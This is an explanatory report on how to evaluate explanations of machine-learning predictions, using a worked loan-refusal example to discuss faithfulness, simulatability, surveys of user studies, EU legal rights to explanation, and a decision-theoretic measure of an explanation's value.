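# How to evaluate explanations of model predictions

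## What an explanation of a prediction is and what it may be for

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from past examples to turn an input, such as a patient's record or a loan application, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a credit decision. Many of the most accurate models combine so many numbers in so many steps that not even their developers can see why a given input led to a given output. In the field known as explainable AI or interpretability, an explanation is information, beyond the prediction itself, given to a person or program to show why the model made that prediction. Researchers have produced dozens of explanation methods but have not agreed on what makes an explanation good. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) call this problem ill-defined because the answer depends on who receives the explanation, their goal and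 the circumstances.

### One refusal explained in four ways

Suppose a bank uses a model that gives every loan applicant a score and approves the loan if the score is 20 or more. The score is yearly income in thousands, minus existing debt in thousands, minus 5 for each late payment in the past two years, minus 6 if the applicant lives in one of a list of postcodes. Real credit models are seldom this simple, and neither the bank's staff nor its customers see the formula. An applicant called Dana earns 40,000, owes 9,000, has made two late payments and lives in a listed postcode. Her score is 40 − 9 − 10 − 6 = 15, and the model refuses her. The bank could explain the refusal in any of these ways:

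- Feature scores, which researchers call feature attribution: income −8, late payments −5, postcode −5, debt −1.
- A counterfactual: with 5,000 more income the model would have approved the loan.
- Similar past cases: three earlier borrowers with nearly the same figures as Dana, two of whom failed to repay.
- A sentence in words: "We declined the loan because your income is modest and your employment history is short."

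The feature scores compare Dana with the bank's average applicant, who earns 48,000, owes 8,000, has one late payment and loses one point for postcode (one applicant in six lives in a listed area). That applicant scores 34 and Dana scores 15, and the four feature scores divide up the 19-point difference. SHAP, a popular method for computing such scores, uses a rule from game theory. It starts from a default applicant, puts in Dana's values one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages over all the orders in which the values could go in. For a model that only adds and subtracts, these averages equal the simple differences above.

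In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for decisions of this kind. A counterfactual explanation states that the model would have returned a different output if certain inputs had been different and all others the same. Ideally, the change to the inputs is as small as possible. Several such explanations can be true at once. Dana would also have got the loan with 5,000 less debt, one fewer late payment, or an address outside the listed postcodes.

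The past cases resemble a demonstration in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on an IBM software toolkit, where a loan officer sees customers similar to the applicant and their repayment outcomes. An explanation in words may come from a second program trained to imitate explanations written by people. It may also come from the model itself, if the model is a language model, and is then called a self-explanation.

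### Aims that pull apart

People want explanations for at least six reasons: to predict what the model will do next, to find its faults, to decide whether to accept its advice, to contest a decision or get a better one next time, to learn about the world, and to build their own or others' trust in the system. Not everyone has the same reasons. Wachter and colleagues write for the person affected by a decision, who wants to understand it, contest it and know what to change. Martens and colleagues list five purposes for organisations, the first of which is getting people to accept and adopt the system. Lay participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) spoke of using explanations to expose discrimination in hiring, and one feared that medical knowledge would be lost if a system diagnosed strokes without explanations.

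The counterfactual is probably the most useful of the four for Dana. It gives her a target, and she will get the loan if she reaches it, provided the bank has not changed the model by then. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) states this assumption explicitly. The target may still be the wrong one. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects that the applicant needs the change she herself would find easiest, and Dana may find it easier to pay off 5,000 of debt than to find a better-paid job.

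The same counterfactual doesn't help an auditor looking for discrimination. It is true, but it leaves out the postcode rule, even though a different postcode alone would have reversed the decision. Martens and colleagues call this cherry-picking. In their example, a bank tells a refused applicant about her income, job tenure and loan amount but deliberately withholds that the model would have approved her if she had been a man.

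The feature scores help the auditor by showing the postcode's contribution, but they don't help Dana much. Income has the largest score, but the four scores don't show whether a higher income would be enough or whether something else would also have to change. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show that presenting the scores better would not solve this problem. One of their comparisons can be adapted to lending. Suppose a strict bank refuses anyone who has a low income or a late payment, and a lenient bank refuses only people who have both. An applicant with both problems must fix both to satisfy the strict bank, but only one to satisfy the lenient bank. Each problem's score is its average effect over the two orders in which the problems can be added. The first problem added causes the refusal at the strict bank, and the second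 causes it at the lenient bank. Each problem comes first in one order and second in the other, so it scores 0.5 at both banks, even though the applicant needs different advice for each bank.

In another example, the feature with the largest score for the prediction (10, against 6 for each of the other two) has no effect on the decision, because the other two features are enough to put the prediction past the threshold.

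The past cases suit the loan officer, who has to accept or override the model's recommendation. Two defaults among three similar borrowers give the officer some reason to accept Dana's refusal, though three cases are very few. Dana can't act on these cases and needs a different explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) matches explanations of a single loan model to their users in this way. The officer gets similar customers, the refused applicant gets factors to change, and the bank executive, who cares more about the model's overall behaviour than about any one customer, gets a simpler approximation of the whole model.

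Using an explanation to learn about the world is harder still. Martens and colleagues point out that why a system denied someone credit is a different question from why that person is not creditworthy. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A doctor who concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk might withhold the treatment that had kept them alive, but the same explanation is valuable to a developer looking for faults in the model.

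### Faithfulness and plausibility

Unlike the other three explanations, Dana's sentence in words cites employment history, which the model does not have as an input. A loan officer would probably still find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful.

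A plausible explanation isn't necessarily faithful to the model's calculation. People find an explanation plausible when it matches what they would expect a sensible decision-maker to consider. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to meet that expectation, but its training doesn't guarantee that the text has anything to do with the model's calculation. A faithful explanation can also be implausible: "your postcode lowered your score by six points" is faithful and may strike Dana as absurd. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) treats a faithful but implausible explanation as a sign of trouble in the model itself, which seems right here.

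Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst possible outcome, since the judge cannot notice the problem. For the same reason, they rule out asking people whether an explanation is faithful, as anyone who understood the model well enough to answer would not need the explanation.

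They also describe a hypothetical system that is useful but entirely unfaithful. It highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for the model's answer, but it picks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the answer when the highlights look sensible and distrust it when they look silly, so they make better decisions even though every highlight is false as an account of the model. This conflicts with Pinto and Paquette's view that an explanation must be fairly faithful to be useful. Their claim holds for finding faults and for contesting a decision, because a false account misleads the auditor or the applicant about what to investigate or challenge. But a signal of when the model is likely to be wrong can be enough for deciding whether to accept its advice.

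Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's workings and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no strictly faithful explanation will ever be found, and they call for measures of how faithful an explanation is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and their indirect tests rest on different assumptions.

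### What "interpretable" means, and how to test for it

Lipton traced much of this confusion to the word "interpretability". Papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and when he compared their motives and technical descriptions, he found that the word covered several distinct ideas. He began by asking why anyone wants an interpretation when a model's accuracy is already known. If trust meant only confidence that the model performs well, an accuracy figure would be enough. People must therefore want things that accuracy doesn't measure, such as fairness, causal knowledge, or good behaviour in conditions unlike those of the training data, and there is no reason to expect one property of a model to provide them all.

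The proposed properties differ. Some concern transparency, or how the model works: whether a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, and whether the training procedure comes with guarantees. Others are post-hoc, which means they concern what someone can learn from a finished model without examining how it works. A model can have some of these properties and lack others. Dana's score is easy to work out in one's head, but nobody could do that if the same kind of sum had 500 inputs. For this reason, Lipton denies that simple types of model are interpretable by nature. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* concludes that every claim of interpretability should specify a definition, and that papers offering post-hoc explanations should state an objective and give evidence of meeting it.

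*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three ways to gather such evidence, from the most realistic and costly to the least. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task. For example, loan officers decide actual applications with and without explanations, and the researcher counts how many bad loans they catch. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so students might guess what the loan model will do with invented applicants. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and scores a measurable proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains.

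The simpler levels of evaluation depend on the more demanding ones. Shortness is a sign of a good explanation only if experiments have shown that short explanations help people, and results from a guessing game with students are useful to a bank only if success in the game is associated with better lending. Doshi-Velez and Kim list both links as open problems. They also accept that some systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation, because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the system works.

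### Predicting the model as a test

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of explanations. Among the simplified tasks, this kind of prediction has drawn particular attention because it gives a numerical measure of understanding. Lipton uses the word more strictly, for a model whose whole calculation a person can carry out. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, as used in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), the person sees an input and its output, then predicts whether and how the output will change when the experimenter alters that input. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally gave that name to a different task, in which the person says what must change to produce a desired output.

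Accuracy alone would credit the explanation with whatever the person could have guessed anyway. Hase and Bansal therefore measure accuracy before and after people see explanations and take the difference, the simulation gain. Suppose a person predicts 12 of 20 loan decisions correctly without explanations and 16 of 20 with them:

simulation gain = 16/20 − 12/20 = 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

The subtraction matters because, if the model refused 12 of the 20 applicants, someone who answered "refused" every time would score 0.60 without understanding the model. Twenty decisions by one person are also weak evidence. If we treat the two rounds as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14, so a gain of 0.20 could easily be luck. The gain can also be negative, when explanations mislead.

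People can succeed at forward simulation even when the explanation is unfaithful. If people with short employment histories also tend to have low incomes, the bank's sentence about employment would help someone predict refusals, even though the model does not use employment. This counts against Pinto and Paquette's view that forward simulation directly measures both faithfulness and intelligibility because people can succeed only if the explanation is accurate and they have understood it.

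Counterfactual simulation would show that sentence to be false if the experimenter changed only the employment history, because the person would expect the model's output to change and it would stay the same. The choice of what to change matters just as much for true explanations. Someone who has read that Dana needed 5,000 more in income can predict that the model would still refuse her with 3,000 more. The same person can only guess whether the model would refuse her with 3,000 less debt, which would also leave her short, at 18 points.

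## What researchers, users and courts ask of explanations

Someone can learn from an explanation to predict a loan model's decisions without learning how an applicant could appeal one. Whether that matters depends on the explanation's purpose, and researchers have not agreed on what explanations are for. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, found that almost none of the papers it covered fully agreed on the goals of an explainable model. Several authors considered trust the main goal, but trust is hard to quantify.

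In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to code the claims of 617 conference papers and questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods.

### What recent papers claim to do

The papers come from six meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences, held from 2023 to 2025. Moshkovitz and colleagues selected abstracts containing words such as "explainable" or "interpretability". They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to discard papers that were not mainly about explaining models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the rest. The questions concern only what a paper claims to do, because the researchers did not trust a language model to judge the quality of the work.

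On average across the six meetings, 77% of papers offered a new explanation method as their main contribution. Only 11% claimed to define explainability or interpretability mathematically, though about 20% were presented as mainly theoretical. While 56% tested faithfulness, only 11% included studies with people, and 4% used a simulation instead. About 17% proposed a new measure of explanation quality, but this doesn't settle which measure to use.

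The figure for definitions probably makes the field look more aimless than it is. A paper that aims to help loan officers catch more bad loans has a clear objective without a formula, and Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical. Their sample also doesn't fully match their argument, because they criticise post-hoc methods but only 25% of the papers claimed to be mainly about those. Half claimed to be about models that are interpretable by design.

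The researchers checked the language model's coding by answering only 25 randomly chosen questions by hand, and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few questions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for rare answers. If no paper included a user study but the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of them, it would report a share of 12%. That is an extreme case, since user studies are easier to recognise than most things on the list. The reported share also stayed between 9% and 11% at all six meetings, although a steady error would produce a steady share too.

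### How practitioners choose and check explanations

Moshkovitz and colleagues excluded nine of the 43 people who answered the questionnaire because those nine worked only with models that are interpretable by design. Most of the remaining 34 were academics, and six worked in industry. Each described a recent project and could select several answers to a question. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust, 18 to debug or improve a model, and three to comply with regulations. The listed goals did not include predicting the model's behaviour or contesting a decision.

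Together, the 34 people had used 40 different explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, with 24 people using 16 different techniques. More people chose a method because it was easy to implement (18) or popular (16) than because rigorous research supported it (10).

Fifteen people checked whether the explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks suited to the subject, 12 used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Eight did not check, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Comparison with expert knowledge, the most popular check, tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Fifteen people said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, 26 reported that the method had helped them moderately or significantly.

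Fifteen out of 34 is 44%, but even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error from 29% to 61%. This sample was not random, and people who like explanation methods may have been more likely to reply. Moshkovitz and colleagues also infer that practitioners ignore quantitative measures because nobody has shown that the measures matter for their work. This is a conjecture, since the published questions do not cover practitioners' reasons.

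Moshkovitz and colleagues propose putting definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, they want experiments with people to validate an automatic measure before anyone relies on it. One objection is that deep learning flourished long before anyone had a theory of it, and explanation methods might do the same. They reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress in its improving predictions on shared benchmarks, whereas explanation research has no such sign. This is a good reply, but it supports agreeing on a measure of success more than it supports formal definitions. One candidate measure, from decision theory, is how much explanations improve people's decisions.

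### How often researchers test explanations on people

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers supported their method only with examples that looked convincing. About 58% used a quantitative measure, and that proportion rose slightly over the period, while the proportion that ran a user study stayed near 22%. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved domain experts, which comes to about 5% of all the papers. The review also divides explanation quality into twelve properties, including faithfulness, size and agreement with people's existing beliefs. Most papers that measured any of these properties measured one or two, and agreement with existing beliefs was among the most common choices.

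Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and found that 128 of these, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

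| Count | Papers covered | How the researchers found user studies | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, twelve AI conferences, 2014–2020 | People read the main text | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability, three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2025 | A language model coded each paper's claims | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 in Scopus, about ten years | Search of titles and abstracts, then reading | 0.7% |

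The search probably explains much of the gap between 0.7% and the other two figures. Suh and colleagues looked for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview". Their list did not include "study", so they missed papers whose abstracts mention only a "user study". They also missed papers that describe their experiments only in the main text. Their count of 128 is therefore a minimum, and their method can't support the "fewer than 1%" in their title. They point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at only 7%. Their total also includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, which may not need a test with ordinary users, though they believe such papers are a small minority.

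The 22% and 11% figures come from different samples of papers, so the gap between them does not show that researchers have become less careful. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, and their twelve conferences covered computer vision, language and web search as well as machine learning. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their coding to smaller sets of papers from 2025, they found user studies in 19% of those from CVPR, a vision conference, and 20% of those from ACL, a language conference, both close to the older figure of 22%.

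User studies can also be poorly designed or reported. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues confirmed had one, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse alternative, which measures plausibility at best.

### Three questions about feature importance

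A careful test still needs a clear object. Hase and Shen (2021), in *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers*, argued that work on feature importance confuses three different questions. For the bank, they would be:

- Does the bank's present model use employment history?
- Do models trained in the same way on the same kind of data tend to use it?
- Does employment history help predict repayment at all, whichever model one uses?

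The answers can differ. Short employment and low income often go together, so one training run may produce a model that relies on income alone, while another with a different random starting point produces one that relies partly on employment. If the bank's present model relies on income alone, a score of zero for employment history is correct for that model but misleading about the training procedure. The bank also could not tell from the score whether people with short employment repay less often. An auditor examining Dana's refusal needs to know about the present model, while a bank deciding which data to collect needs to know about repayment.

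Tests that alter an input to a finished model give evidence about that model, while tests that retrain without a feature give evidence about the training procedure. Moshkovitz and colleagues list both among the usual tests of faithfulness and note that a method may pass some tests and fail others, which leads to disputes over whether it is faithful. In some of these disputes, the two sides may be addressing different questions. Hase and Shen complained that it was hard to find direct comparisons between more than a couple of papers on any one question.

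Their diagnosis is the opinion of two researchers who had read a non-random set of papers, and it concerns only feature importance. The 2026 coding cannot show whether things have improved, because none of its 20 questions covers which of the three a paper addresses. The questionnaire gives a small hint. Of the 34 respondents, 24 used feature attribution and 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, so at least ten did both in the same project. Scores from one model describe the data only as far as that model has learned it well. Some of these respondents may have allowed for this, but the confusion that Hase and Shen described could still easily occur.

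### What people want in different situations

Researchers might agree more easily on criteria for one use at a time. For *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with financial investments to rate from 1 to 5 how important twelve qualities of an explanation were in six situations. Each specialist considered one of five applications, such as loan decisions or medical diagnosis, while the crowd workers all considered a system that advises on personal investments. The averages below combine both groups and cover four of the qualities in four of the situations.

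| Quality of the explanation | Judging what the system can do | Deciding with its advice | Learning about the subject | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Conveys the model's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.06 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |
| Complete | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.03 | 4.28 |

Completeness, meaning that an explanation covers everything the model uses or applies to many of its decisions, varies most in importance across situations. Auditors need it, but people deciding on a single case can do without it and care more about how certain the prediction is. Ease of understanding matters least in an audit, where people have time to study a difficult explanation. Faithfulness had the highest average rating overall, though participants would accept a somewhat less faithful explanation if it was clearer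 when they were getting to know a system. They also gave a high overall rating (4.27) to disclosure of an explanation's limits, which few current methods provide. Crowd workers rated explanations tailored to the individual higher than specialists did (3.88 versus 3.14).

These ratings are opinions from a small number of people, and someone who considers faithfulness important may be unable to tell whether an explanation is faithful. Among the specialists, the ratings of the qualities depended on the situation, with a reported p-value of 0.038, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But the test statistic printed beside it is the same as the one for another effect and would give a far smaller p-value, so at least one of the two numbers must be a misprint.

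Liao and colleagues point out that experiments in which people predict a model's outputs do not measure whether an explanation conveys uncertainty, the quality that participants ranked first for making decisions with a model's advice. A loan officer who can predict all of a model's outputs may still not know which of them are wrong. Liao and colleagues suggest a direct test, in which people judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain.

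### The legal right to an explanation

Dana wants to contest a refusal, which none of the six situations covers. If she lives in the European Union, the law gives her some help. The main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025.

An Austrian telephone operator refused a customer a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, or at least had not adequately explained why it could not. The court that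 had to enforce this decision did not know what the company should hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice.

Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a credit assessment, and the telephone operator had refused the contract. An earlier ruling, SCHUFA, covers this arrangement. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions can apply to the company that calculates a score if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. SCHUFA did not decide how much the affected person may learn about the calculation.

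The Court has held that the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made, as Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* (2025) reports. A lawyer's case note, the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, summarises the duty as explaining the procedure and principles rather than disclosing the algorithm. For cases where a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the note refers to in camera proceedings, in which a court examines the material in private.

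An explanation must be more than plausible to meet this standard. The bank's sentence about Dana's employment history should fail, however convincing it sounds, because the model never used that history to reach its decision. Her feature scores and her counterfactual are more likely to pass, and neither discloses the whole formula. The scores would reveal the postcode rule, which she might challenge as discriminatory, and the counterfactual would show whether correcting a mistake in her recorded income could reverse the refusal. But the standard doesn't specify how clear or faithful an explanation must be, and a judge who cannot inspect the model would struggle to check whether an explanation is faithful.

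The EU's newer law on artificial intelligence, the *EU AI Act*, adds a second right. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, points out that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Dana's refusal could therefore qualify.

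Dana could then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Both concern the bank's decision, and the model's prediction is only one part of that. The bank might argue that it had complied by telling her that an officer relied on a credit score and that her income was low, without explaining how the model produced the score. If courts accepted that argument, the bank could satisfy Article 86 while telling her less than the GDPR requires.

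It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*, 2026). According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, it postponed the rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. But the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), says that the general date still stands and that the Omnibus delays only particular obligations and categories of system.

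*The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by another law firm, Kennedys, describes the original proposal as delaying Chapter III of the Act. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX, so it has applied since August 2026 if the final law delays only Chapter III. A bank could argue that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rule for classifying systems as high-risk is in Chapter III and so does not apply until December 2027. That argument has some force, and Dana would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before then, but the GDPR right already applies.

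## The value of an explanation as a gain in decision quality

Dana has a legal right to an explanation, but the law has no scale for how good it must be. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers one way to build such a scale. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025; revised version published at ICML as Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) proposes measuring an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions in a specified task. Under this proposal, anyone who claims that an explanation is useful must first name the decision it should improve.

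### The parts of a decision problem

To specify a task, the evaluator lists the possible actions, the possible states of the world, and a utility, which is a score for each action in each state. For example, a bank can lend or refuse, and the applicant would either repay or default. The utility might be 1 for a right decision (lending to someone who would repay, or refusing someone who would default) and 0 for a wrong one. The decision-maker does not know the state but sees signals about it, such as the applicant's record, the model's prediction and an explanation. The evaluator also needs to know how often each signal occurs with each state, and usually estimates this from past cases.

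Two scores then show how much the signals could matter. The baseline is the best average score without any signals, when the decision-maker knows only how common each state is and has to take the same action every time. The benchmark is the best average score with the signals. An ideal reasoner reaches it by working out the probability of each state given the signals and then taking the action with the highest expected utility. If R is the best attainable score, a an action, s the state, v a signal and u the utility:

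R(no signal) = maximum over a of the average of u(a, s)

R(signal) = average over v of [maximum over a of the average of u(a, s) given v]

The second formula allows a different action for each signal. The difference between the two scores is the value of the information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that this value can never be negative, because an ideal reasoner can always ignore a signal. Real people, however, can do worse with a signal than without it.

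### Three values for one loan decision

Suppose that half of a bank's applicants have a feature x = 1, such as a steady pattern of deposits in their bank statements, and repay with probability 0.9. The other half have x = 0 and repay with probability 0.3. The loan officer has to find x by reading the statements and sometimes gets it wrong. An officer who misreads x refuses applicants with x = 1, which is the right decision 10% of the time, and lends to applicants with x = 0, which is right 30% of the time, so these decisions are right 20% of the time on average.

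| How the officer decides | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always lends | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Reads x correctly 80% of the time | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Reads x correctly 90% of the time | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Always reads x correctly | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.80 |

Even an officer who uses x perfectly gets the wrong result for one applicant in five. If the officer lends to an applicant with x = 1 who then defaults, the decision was still good, because no one could have predicted the default from the available information.

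The **theoretic value** of an explanation is the benchmark minus the baseline, here 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. It measures the information in the input rather than the explanation itself, because an explanation could help someone use that information.

The **human-complementary value** is how much the input would raise the score of an ideal reasoner who already had the person's decisions. For the officer who reads x correctly 80% of the time, 78% of the applicants the officer accepts would repay, as would 42% of those the officer refuses. An ideal reasoner who saw only these decisions would therefore follow them and score 0.68. Adding x raises the score to 0.80, so the human-complementary value is 0.12.

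The **behavioural value** is the change in people's average score that an explanation causes. If an explanation helps the officer read x correctly 90% of the time, the score rises from 0.68 to 0.74. The behavioural value is then 0.06, half of the 0.12 available.

In this example the human-complementary value equals the officer's shortfall, but the two can differ. An officer who read x correctly only 20% of the time would score 0.32 and have 0.48 to gain. The human-complementary value would still be 0.12, because an ideal reasoner would reverse every decision the officer made and score 0.68. This value measures the information missing from people's decisions, however badly they use what they have. For the same reason, a behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value. An explanation that raised this officer's score from 0.32 to 0.74 would have a behavioural value of 0.42. A behavioural value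 can also be negative, as when an explanation reduces correct reading from 80% to 70% and so lowers the score by 0.06.

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the first two values with house prices. If an ideal reasoner who knows only the general distribution of prices learns a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material, the average percentage error falls by 24.2 points. If the reasoner already has human estimates, the same three facts reduce the error by only 9 points, because the estimates reflect much of the same information.

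They recommend checking the theoretic and human-complementary values before running an experiment with people. If half of the applicants repaid with probability 0.65 and the other half with probability 0.55, the bank should lend to everyone. Perfect use of x would score 0.60, the same as always lending, so an experiment on this task would show no benefit however good the explanation of x was.

If both values are large enough, the evaluator runs the experiment and compares the behavioural value with them. Participants need to know the possible actions and states, how common each state is, and the scoring rule. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman criticizes researchers for often giving people one scoring rule, or none, and then judging them by another. For example, a loan officer who tries only to avoid defaults will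 appear to make poor decisions under a rule that penalizes refusing a good customer as much as lending to one who defaults.

### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner

Suppose a fixed procedure computes an explanation z from the input x and the model's prediction ŷ. SHAP scores and counterfactuals for a given model fit this description. For an ideal reasoner who already has x and ŷ, such an explanation has no value. The proof is short:

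1. Take any rule for deciding from x, ŷ and z. Wherever the rule uses z, substitute the procedure that computes z from x and ŷ. The new rule needs only x and ŷ and makes the same decision in every case, so the best score with the explanation cannot be higher than the best score without it.
2. Take any rule for deciding from x and ŷ. Someone who also has z can follow the same rule and ignore z, so the best score with the explanation cannot be lower.
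3. The two best scores are therefore equal: R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ).

In the loan example, a reasoner who sees x = 1 knows that the chance of repayment is 0.9. If the bank adds "the model predicts repayment because x = 1", the chance is still 0.9 and the best decision is still to lend. Randomness in the procedure would not change this if it were unrelated to whether the applicant repays.

Hullman and colleagues derive the result from David Blackwell's 1953 theorem. It states that a signal produced from another signal, without further information about the state, never supports better decisions than the original. The theorem also applies to the prediction, since the model computes it from the input. The ideal reasoner therefore needs neither the explanation nor the model. This is a strong idealisation, because such a reasoner already knows the true repayment rate for every possible record, and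 a bank trains a model because it doesn't know these rates.

The best attainable score therefore depends on the task and the input, and changing the explanation method cannot raise it. A bank that replaces SHAP scores with counterfactuals can only change how close its staff come to that maximum of 0.80.

Something similar happens in ordinary conversation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) describes a man who asks a friend why she is so tanned. "I was just in Rome" is a good answer if he didn't know about her trip, but it may be a poor one if he already knew about it.

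### Why it can still help people

The proof assumes that the reasoner has unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. A reasoner with unlimited computing power can turn an encrypted message into its decrypted text and back, so the two contain the same information for that reasoner. A person can read only the decrypted text, so decryption creates usable information. Xu and colleagues measure usable information by specifying the set of prediction methods available to the reasoner and taking the difference between the best performance within that set with and without the signal. Processing a signal can add usable information when the set is limited, but not when it includes every possible method.

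The officer in the loan example is limited in this way, because the statements contain x but the officer finds it only 80% of the time. An explanation that points out the regular deposits adds no information to the statements, but it can raise that rate to 90%.

Hullman and colleagues would call this officer misinformed, meaning that the officer decides using a blurred version of the input. They also describe a misoptimising person, who knows the probabilities but does not always choose the best action. An explanation might help such a person judge whether the model is right. For example, an experienced officer could check whether the features with the highest scores usually matter for repayment, and rely on the prediction more if they do. This check is only as good as the officer's knowledge of lending. Someone who knows nothing about lending cannot judge whether "because x = 1" is a good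 reason, and would need a direct statement such as "this prediction has a 90% chance of being right".

People can leave much of the information in a model's predictions unused. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured this in an experiment where people decided first alone and then with an AI's predictions. The predictions contained about 65% of the total possible information value. People's decisions contained about 15% before they saw the predictions and about 30% after, so they would have done better by following the AI.

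Explanations can focus on information that people miss. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests directing attention to signals that the AI's predictions reflect but human decisions do not. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains a language model to find and describe information that would complement existing decisions. Both define the missing information by what an ideal decision-maker could do with it, so experiments are still needed to show that people can use it.

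### When the explanation carries new facts

The redundancy result also doesn't apply when the user lacks some of the information the explanation was derived from, even if the user reasons perfectly. An officer who sees only the model's recommendation can learn about the applicant from an explanation that mentions regular deposits. An officer who doesn't know how often people with x = 1 repay can learn about this from an explanation that shows similar past cases.

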